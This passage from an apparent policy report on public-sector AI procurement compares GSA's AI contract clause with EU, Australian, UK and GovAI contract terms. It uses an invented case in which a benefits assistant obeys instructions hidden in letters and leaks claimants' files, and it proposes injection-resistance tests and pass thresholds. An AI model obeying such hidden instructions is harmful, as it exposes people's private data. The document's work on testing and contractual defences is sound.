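- measures to prevent a repeat

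The vendor then had to send daily updates until it resolved the incident. It also had to keep the relevant logs, copies of affected systems and other evidence for at least 90 days. In the invented case, the supplier should therefore have stopped its automatic deletion when the agency first called on Tuesday morning. The agency would then have had all the logs and could have written to 36 people instead of 177.

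The June draft kept the 72-hour incident notice and the daily updates, according to the law firm Venable (2026). It is unclear whether either is in the final clause. Neither appears in Will's list of the main changes since June. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) covers several of the final paragraphs but doesn't mention the notice, the updates or the disclosure of models. An omission from a summary is weak evidence, so an agency should check the text of the clause attached to RGO-2026-01. If the incident notice is missing, the agency can add one to its own order, and the March wording is a good starting point.

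Even the stronger notice would arrive too late to contain an attack. In the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, the attacker was trying stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious release. A report on the third day would mostly help an agency work out whose data had leaked and which authorities to tell.

### Notice of changes

The seven-day notice covers material changes that increase bias in a model's answers, weaken its safeguards or behavioural limits, or make it less accurate or capable. Zava reports that the vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Within the clause, this notice requirement best fits silent changes in behaviour.

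The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, though, not when it happens. Suppose the model developer updates the assistant's model on 1 March and the new version sometimes discusses one claimant's case with another claimant. If the vendor's monthly test finds this on 21 March, the vendor can wait until 28 March to tell the agency, by which time the assistant could have been leaking information for 27 days. A vendor that never tests may never identify a change, and so may never have to report one.

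The vendor also decides, at least at first, whether a change is "material". ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked GSA to replace absolute wording on material changes with a risk-based standard. This could spare agencies dozens of trivial notices, but it would also leave vendors with another judgement to make, and they often know less than the agency about how a small change in refusals could affect claimants.

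An agency can reduce its dependence on these judgements by listing a few changes that always count, such as a new underlying model, a rewritten system prompt or a filter the vendor has switched off. It could also ask for the number of trials and the failure rates behind each evaluation, since a description of the "evaluation approach" need not include them.

The June draft would have required vendors to give agencies 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model or changing how they protect data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Accounts of the final clause do not mention this duty, so an agency would need to check the final text for it as well.

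### Access to a successor model

Before a vendor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model and its documentation while the old model is still available. This overlap should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency could use that time to repeat its own tests, such as the one using 300 letters with hidden instructions, and compare the two models' failure rates while it can still return to the old model.

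"Reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee, and many suppliers don't control the model they sell. If another company withdraws the model, the supplier must tell the government within five business days of learning about it and use best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

In an example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November. A supplier that took the full five business days would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the successor is ready. If a developer gave only 30 days' notice, the same delay could leave about 23 days, and the agency would have to shorten its tests or switch to a fallback.

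Testing tools can also be discontinued. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on the same day the Claude model retired. An agency that had built its tests on that dashboard would have had to rebuild them while evaluating a replacement model. It is safer for an agency to keep the test letters and scoring method in its own files.

### Tests, records and the right to suspend

The government may run automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured" for its users, which gives an agency the permission it needs to test its own assistant. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools and connections for these tests, whereas the March draft required the vendor to provide them.

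The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, so tests for prompt injection should be allowed. Testing by a human red team might not be, because the right to test covers automated assessments. The agency should also be careful when testing a live system, because a successful attack could expose a real claimant's file. It could ask the supplier for a test account with the same settings but access only to invented files.

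For agents, the vendor must provide summaries of the intermediate actions, the model chosen for each answer, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The government must be able to fetch these through a documented software connection that includes an audit trail for administrators. In the invented leak, the list of retrieved sources would have led the agency to the housing guide.

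This duty covers only functions that the system both performs and records. A vendor that records little therefore has little to provide, and a summary may omit an important tool call. The March draft required more detail, including a rationale for each choice of model, links to sources and the relevant extracts. If a required function does not exist when the government awards the contract, the final clause lets the vendor develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim method. Zava recommends retrieving one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing. The clause describes the records as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so investigators should treat them as a log of events, not as an account of why the model acted.

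The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. In June, it could suspend use only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, which might have led to a dispute about whether a problem existed. An assistant's owner can now act on a suspicion and investigate later, though she still needs the agency's authority and a key she can revoke.

At the end of the contract, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and document the deletion, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The duty extends to fine-tuned models, search indexes, caches and backups, where copies of a leaked file could otherwise survive. Because deletion can also destroy evidence, an agency that is still investigating an incident when its contract ends should give that written direction before the vendor starts deleting.

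### Industry's objections

In much of the criticism, suppliers told GSA that they could not impose the government's terms on the companies whose models they use. BSA, a software industry association, described this as an inability to "flow up" requirements to model developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly argued that a firm that integrates someone else's model cannot control that model or make its developer disclose intermediate steps.

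These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but their point about control is sound. The benefits agency's supplier cannot disclose information it has never received. But the supplier has a contract with the model developer, so it is better placed than the agency to ask for that information. If government contracts never required it, suppliers would have less reason to ask.

GSA changed the flowdown rules, which determine the terms a main contractor must pass to its subcontractors. The June draft had a separate set of duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes this approach. It applies to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a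 model as part of the product. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must make best efforts to vet these subcontractors. It can show compliance through their written statements and its own records.

This rule is easier to follow, but it leaves out some of the organisations that know the most during an incident. The maintainers of a library such as LiteLLM never see an agency's data when a supplier runs the library on the supplier's own servers. A developer that publishes a model for download may know where the training data came from, but it doesn't handle government data either, so neither would normally be a subcontractor under the final definition. The clause would cover a developer that runs the model on its own servers, because that developer receives the government's data.

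The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, told GSA that flowdown duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's weights but not its training code and data. It also asked for a phased timetable. GSA gave a partial exemption, under which contractors need not pass on the terms about foreign ownership and control for open-source components or "fully open" models, whose code and data are also published. Will points out that open-weight models do not get this exemption. One security argument for the distinction is that outsiders can search training data for poisoning only if it is published.

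Other critics objected to the burden. In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that unnecessary requirements could drive companies out of the government market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the revised draft.

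Some protections for vendors had already appeared in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exemption for trade secrets from having to provide documentation, and a chance to correct a fault before the government terminates a contract for cause. During an incident, a supplier might use the trade-secret exemption to withhold a system prompt or a description of a filter. The law firm PilieroMazza adds that a cloud service could meet the requirement to keep government data separate by staying within its authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The final clause also caps what a vendor owes for shutting a system down after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

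Civil-liberties groups feared that officials could use "unbiased AI principles" to put political pressure on vendors. GSA removed most of that language, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant in the part about government tests. The vagueness also affects security teams, because a vendor that expects a politically motivated test has a reason to interpret the testing right narrowly, and agencies need that same right to test for prompt injection.

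### Before, during and after an incident

The table applies the duties in the final clause to the benefits agency, on the assumption that it buys through GSA.

| Stage | Duty | How the agency could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Guidance where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the system | Choose safeguards and permissions |
| Before | Government tests on the deployed system | Measure how often hidden instructions work |
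| Before | Access to a successor model | Test a replacement before the old model disappears |
| During | Right to suspend | Stop the assistant without first proving a fault |
| During | Seven-day notice of weaker safeguards | Check whether a recent change explains the odd answers |
| During and after | 72-hour notice of a material violation | Learn about failures that only the vendor can see |
| After | Records of agents' actions and sources | Trace the cause and find other affected people |
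| After | Documented deletion | Confirm that the vendor has removed leaked copies |

The clause would have helped little in the LiteLLM case, where the agency needed to know whether its assistant contained a malicious release. The March draft did not require a component inventory, and accounts of the final clause describe no such requirement, although GSA finished the clause four months after the G7 agencies published their minimum elements. The draft's disclosure would have identified the AI systems in use but not the libraries inside them. The seven-day notice might not apply either, because an infected server can keep giving normal answers with all its safeguards running.

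The agency could ask for an inventory in its own order and set the format, how often the supplier updates it, and how quickly the supplier must answer questions about a new vulnerability. It should also ask who the emergency contact is, how long logs last, and whether the assistant keeps a memory. These routine facts determined how the invented incident turned out, and a supplier can disclose them with almost no effort, but no duty to do so appears in the published accounts.

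### Defence contracts and wider breach rules

For years, the Defense Department's standard cyber clause has required contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects protected defence information or a contractor's system that holds such information. Contractors must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. GSA's March draft used the same two periods. The defence clause covers an AI system that handles the protected information, but it would not normally cover a model that simply becomes less accurate.

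Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, signed in December 2025, requires the department to create a security framework for the AI it buys and write it into its procurement rules. The framework must cover risks such as tampering and poisoned data. The section applies to the department, so a vendor has new duties only once those rules are included in its contract.

A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires CISA to write a broader 72-hour rule. Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, companies, including those that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, would report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and the duty to report begins only when one takes effect. The reports would go to CISA, so an agency would still need its own contract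 term to hear from its supplier directly.

In October 2023, the government's procurement regulators proposed a stricter rule for contractors. It would require a first report within eight hours of discovering an incident, updates every 72 hours, and a software bill of materials for software used in performing a contract. The proposal is not binding, but an agency can adopt its terms. The eight-hour report would give responders a better chance to contain an attack than any deadline in GSA's clause, and the bill of materials would let them start searching for a compromised library before the supplier responds.

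## Contract terms used by European and other public buyers

Buyers outside the US federal government can also start from existing terms. The European Commission and the Australian government publish model clauses for buying AI, the UK publishes guidance, and the GovAI Coalition of American public agencies publishes a disclosure form and a contract addendum. A small buyer can copy any of these quickly, but completing them takes more knowledge, and a large supplier may refuse to sign the resulting contract.

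### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) came out in March 2025 alongside a "light" version for systems that are not high-risk. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, which the Commission calls a working document, not its official position. The clauses do not cover matters such as price, delivery and liability, so a buyer attaches them to an agreement that does.

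The clauses largely repeat the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a buyer can make many of those duties binding by contract before they take effect in law. They also go further than the Act by requiring the supplier to give the buyer the technical documentation, which the Act reserves for the authorities. This documentation includes the versions of relevant software and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

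Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The buyer can insist on a test in its own environment, which for the benefits assistant would include the documents the assistant retrieves. The supplier must also build in a way for staff to halt the system safely, and must keep the logs it controls until the contract ends. That duty would have preserved the two hours of logs that the agency lost in the invented leak. The buyer gets live access to the logs only if it selects that option.

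The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year or after a substantial modification, and the audit can include staff interviews and visits to the supplier's premises. The buyer pays the auditor, and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach. An incident alone does not entitle the buyer to an extra audit, so an agency that audited in March might have to rely on its general right to request information after a leak in June.

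The terms on incident notice are weaker. The supplier must have procedures for reporting serious incidents and must tell the buyer when it corrects a breach of the clauses, but it has no deadline for telling the buyer that something has gone wrong.

According to an article-by-article comparison on the Oregon State Bar's technology-law site, the light version has much the same terms on risk management, documentation, logs and cybersecurity as the high-risk version, but omits those on quality-management systems, conformity assessment and audits. The benefits assistant would probably count as light, so the agency would have no right to audit the supplier, even though a leak would expose the same files. The agency could gain that right by choosing the high-risk version anyway or by copying its audit article into the light one.

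### What the buyer must fill in

The clauses refer to eight annexes, which vary in how much the Commission has already written.

| Annex | What the template provides | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|
| A: system and purpose | Two prompts | A description of the system and its intended use |
| B: datasets | Two empty tables | Each dataset, who may use it, and whether the supplier must destroy it or hand it over |
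| C: technical documentation | A detailed minimum list | Only extra requirements |
| D: instructions for use | A detailed minimum list | Only extra requirements |
| E: transparency | One prompt | All the measures |
| F: human oversight | One prompt | All the measures, if the buyer uses this option |
| G: accuracy | One line | The metrics and the required levels |
| H: robustness, safety and cybersecurity | A prompt and a list of possible attacks | The measures and any thresholds |

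Annex H mentions poisoned training data, tampered components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no level of resistance to any of them and does not mention prompt injection by name.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the clauses' article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell" because Annexes G and H are supposed to supply all its substance. He had made the same criticism of the 2023 version. He expected buyers to fill the gaps by citing a technical standard, negotiating, or asking bidders to propose terms, any of which would leave the buyer following rules someone else chose. He argued that the few buyers able to write good annexes would hardly need the model clauses.

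There is some evidence that buyers lack knowledge about the AI they procure. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* discusses a report by a group of UK regulators, who held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. Some buyers struggled to recognise that a product contained an algorithmic system. Some vendors complained that competitors won contracts by quoting whichever performance metric was highest. Sanchez-Graells acknowledges that the sample was small.

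The best reply is that the Commission could not sensibly have filled in these annexes itself. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot for library opening hours would be far too high in one that advises people about their rent. Asking bidders to propose a level also lets the buyer compare proposals, though this helps little if every bidder proposes an easy test. The reply is therefore convincing only if an ordinary buyer can write a useful entry.

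### Drafting one cybersecurity entry

For the benefits assistant, an entry in Annex H might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The assistant must resist instructions hidden in documents that tell it to reveal, change or send another person's data. |
| Threshold | The agency provides 500 letters with hidden instructions, which the supplier has not seen. With its normal settings and invented claimant files, the assistant may obey no more than one. |
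| Evidence | Within five working days, the supplier gives the agency the transcripts, the model version and a list of the safeguards that were on. It repeats the test, with new letters, after any change to the model, its instructions or its filters. |
| Remedy | If the assistant fails, it loses access to claimant files, and the agency stops paying for that function until it passes. If it has not passed within 60 days, the agency may end the contract without penalty. |

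The threshold was the hardest part to choose. "No failures in 300 letters" is a worse rule, though it sounds stricter. The table assumes that the letters succeed or fail independently.

| Rule | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 letters | 74% | 5% |
| At most one failure in 500 letters | 91% | 4% |

The first rule would reject a good product about one time in four. Few procurement officers would think to calculate this, so Sanchez-Graells is right about the first buyer to attempt an entry. The second buyer could copy the entry and change only the documents and the harm, which supports his proposal for a library of well-developed options for each annex.

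A library would still require some expertise. Any product will pass if the letters are weak, and writing good ones requires a security tester. Several agencies could share a tester.

The wording also suits a supplier that does not control its model. The entry specifies a result, so the supplier can pass by scanning documents or narrowing the assistant's permissions, without asking the model developer for anything.

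### Australia's contract template

Australia considered the EU's AI clauses when drafting its own, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* builds on the Australian clauses and is much more specific about incidents. It has one set of terms for off-the-shelf products and another for systems that the seller tailors or builds for the buyer.

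A seller of an off-the-shelf product must notify the buyer immediately if it knows of or suspects an AI incident or hazard, and must follow the buyer's reasonable directions. The buyer can add other triggers, such as incorrect answers, which would cover a chatbot that invents a refund policy. The product must also have a "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate.

The template's general security terms would have been useful in the LiteLLM case. The seller must immediately report any suspicion that harmful code has entered the product, or the systems used to support it, during provision of the service. An optional clause requires the seller to monitor its open-source code and report vulnerabilities immediately. The buyer may also review the supply chain at any time, set a deadline for the seller's answers, and order the seller to stop using a particular supplier. None of these terms gives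 the buyer a component inventory it could search itself.

One term goes too far by requiring the seller of an off-the-shelf product to stop the whole system as soon as the seller learns of an incident or a hazard. If the parties define a hazard as broadly as the OECD does, the seller would have to switch the assistant off for everyone over any known weakness to prompt injection. The terms for tailored systems make this duty optional and require the seller to consult the buyer first if stopping the system would do worse, irreversible harm.

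Buyers of tailored systems can also require the seller to keep earlier versions, restore one on request, and report the results of each test case every three months. But buyers have to fill in how many versions the seller keeps, for how long, and what it tests. *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* (Pollock, 2026) reports that users of the Australian government's digital marketplace asked for clearer guidance on AI provisions, among other things.

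### UK guidance and the GovAI Coalition's forms

The UK relies more on advice to buyers. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017*, a policy note for central government bodies, keeps the policy of an earlier note, which offered optional questions to find out whether AI is used in a bid or in the service itself. Some buyers can learn from the answers about AI they would otherwise miss, but incident responders also need to know which model is used.

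The UK Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* lists security testing among the buyer's tasks once a contract is running. The UK government's procurement guidelines, as summarised by Local Government Lawyer, recommend choosing suppliers that can show good practice in model testing and security. A supplier is obliged to do these things only if the buyer writes them into the contract.

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has 23 open questions for vendors. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* includes questions that would help with silent changes in behaviour, such as how often the vendor updates its models, whether the user can stay on the current model, and what documentation comes with a new version. Other questions cover performance metrics and current results.

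A vendor's answers on a form are binding only if the contract makes them so. The GovAI Coalition also has a template vendor agreement, which it describes as a legal addendum of standards and requirements for AI systems. A city could attach the completed FactSheet to this addendum and make the vendor responsible for errors in the FactSheet. Before signing, the city should check that the addendum sets a deadline for reporting incidents and requires the vendor to help investigators.

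| Document | Component disclosure | Test results | Incident notice | Help with an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk clauses | Third-party models and tools, and relevant software versions | Yes, with signed reports | No deadline | Yes, through information requests and audits |
| EU light clauses | Much the same | Much the same | No deadline | No audit right |
| Australian template | On request, by supplier; no inventory | Optional regular reports for tailored systems | Immediate | Seller must follow reasonable directions |
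| UK guidance | Optional questions about AI use | Advises buyers to seek evidence of testing | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |
| GovAI FactSheet | General questions about the model and data | Requested, but voluntary | None | None |

### What a small city can obtain

Suppose a city of 30,000 people wants an assistant like the benefits agency's and would pay $40,000 a year for it. If the supplier's lawyers spent 50 hours on the city's changes at $400 an hour, their work would cost $20,000, half of the first year's revenue from the sale, and the supplier might prefer to lose the customer. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about matters such as transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

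The city will probably do better by asking for things the supplier already has, such as an emergency phone number, test reports and a way to export logs. These cost little to provide, whereas a site inspection or a custom security test costs a lot. The city also has more leverage before signing or shortly before renewal than during an incident.

Shared templates save drafting work, and a supplier that has answered a standard form once can reuse its answers. The GovAI Coalition counted more than 850 member agencies in August 2025, which gives vendors a reason to complete its forms. Vendors that join its registry also pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for each AI system they intend to sell to government. But if each agency still negotiates alone, a supplier can refuse the template in each negotiation.

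If 40 such cities bought jointly through one contract worth $1.6 million a year, the same $20,000 of legal work would cost the supplier just over 1% of its first-year revenue from the contract. Central buyers can already exclude a supplier's own terms. For example, an order published on the UK's Contracts Finder, made under a central purchasing system for AI, began in January 2026 and states that no other supplier terms apply. Australia's template similarly cancels any terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree".

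Small buyers can sometimes buy through shared contracts. Buying for Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement* tells agencies in that Australian state to buy AI through statewide arrangements where they exist. GovAI Coalition members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025, and Cities Today's *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* describes a shared library of such agreements. The number of contracts does not show whether their terms were better. A city that joins another agency's contract also accepts any gaps in its terms, and should check that the supplier would notify every participating city of an incident, not only the agency that negotiated the contract.

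### Whether vendors comply and buyers enforce

The best evidence on what vendors disclose comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* by Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026). They scored 39 completed GovAI FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who worked for vendors or public agencies. Vendors described the intended use of their products fairly well, with 16 FactSheets getting the top score, but 22 got the lowest score on training data.

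Twenty-one FactSheets included no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. One vendor that gave a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. The coalition mainly reviews forms for completeness rather than accuracy, so a vendor can keep its pledge without giving a security team useful information.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors treat the forms partly as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them. They also worry that competitors will use public-records laws to obtain whatever vendors tell a government. Vendors that build on another company's model often lack the requested facts. One agency employee said that a vendor had been more open because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap.

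These findings may not apply to the largest suppliers, because the vendors interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer. FactSheets are also voluntary, and vendors might give better answers under a contract with confidentiality terms and penalties. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the form to start a conversation and to rely on audits, pilots or tests for the evaluation itself.

Some agencies use certificates as a shortcut, but the common ones cover a company's general practices rather than how its model behaves. A notice republished by WiredGov in May 2026 calls for certification of individual products. Such certification could help small buyers a great deal if each certificate named the version the assessors tested.

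There is less evidence on enforcement. The model clauses come with no figures on how often buyers have audited a supplier, withheld payment or ended a contract. A case from Michigan shows how little scrutiny a contract can get even after a serious failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the state's unemployment agency signed a contract in 2013 for a system with automated fraud detection. By 2015 the system had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The state replaced it in 2022 under a larger contract, and the federation found no meaningful scrutiny of whether the state's purchasing had improved.

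A small city is unlikely to sue a large supplier over a late notice. It needs remedies it can use by itself, such as deducting money from the next invoice or revoking a key.

### Minimum terms for a small buyer

The terms below would suit the small city's assistant. The time periods are suggestions, and a lawyer should fit them to the rest of the contract.

| Term | Decision it supports | What to do if the supplier refuses |
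|---|---|---|
| A security contact who answers at any hour | Whom to call before evidence disappears | Run the assistant only during the supplier's support hours |
| First notice within 24 hours of suspecting an incident or malicious code, even if the facts are incomplete | Whether to cut off access to files | Subscribe to the supplier's public security notices |
| An off switch, and a separate key for each data source, under the city's control | How much to stop | Give the assistant no access to personal files |
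| Logs of prompts, answers, retrieved documents and tool calls for 90 days, with export and no deletion during an incident | Which residents to notify | Save a copy of every conversation on the city's own systems |
| Dated notice of changes to the model, instructions, filters or memory, 14 days ahead if planned and the same day if urgent | Whether to suspect an update, and whether to ask for the old version | Run the same 50 test questions every week |
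| An answer within 24 hours on whether the service contains, or recently contained, a named component and version | Whether a new supply-chain attack affects the city | Treat silence as a "yes" and replace the keys |
| Existing test results, and permission for the city to run its own tests | Which files the assistant may open | Limit it to public information |
| Help with investigations, and a written account of the cause within 30 days | Whether to restore full service | Restore only the functions that the city can check itself |

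The city could deduct 10% of that month's fee for each missed deadline and end the contract without penalty after three. The supplier might negotiate a lower percentage, but even a small deduction spares the city having to prove how much a late notice cost it.

Under the component term, a supplier must answer the buyer's questions about components but need not hand over the full list. This suits a city with only a few AI systems, because it can question each supplier quickly. It also means the city holds no list that a thief could steal or a competitor could request under public-records law. An agency with 120 systems would still need the full lists.

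If the supplier will agree to only a few terms, the city should put the contact, the switch and the logs first. They require little from the supplier, and the city would need them within the first hour of an incident. Notice of changes should come next, because a city that tests its assistant every week may still not know why the answers have changed. If a supplier refuses both the separate keys and the logs, its product may still be useful for questions about parking and library hours, but the city should not connect that product to residents' files.
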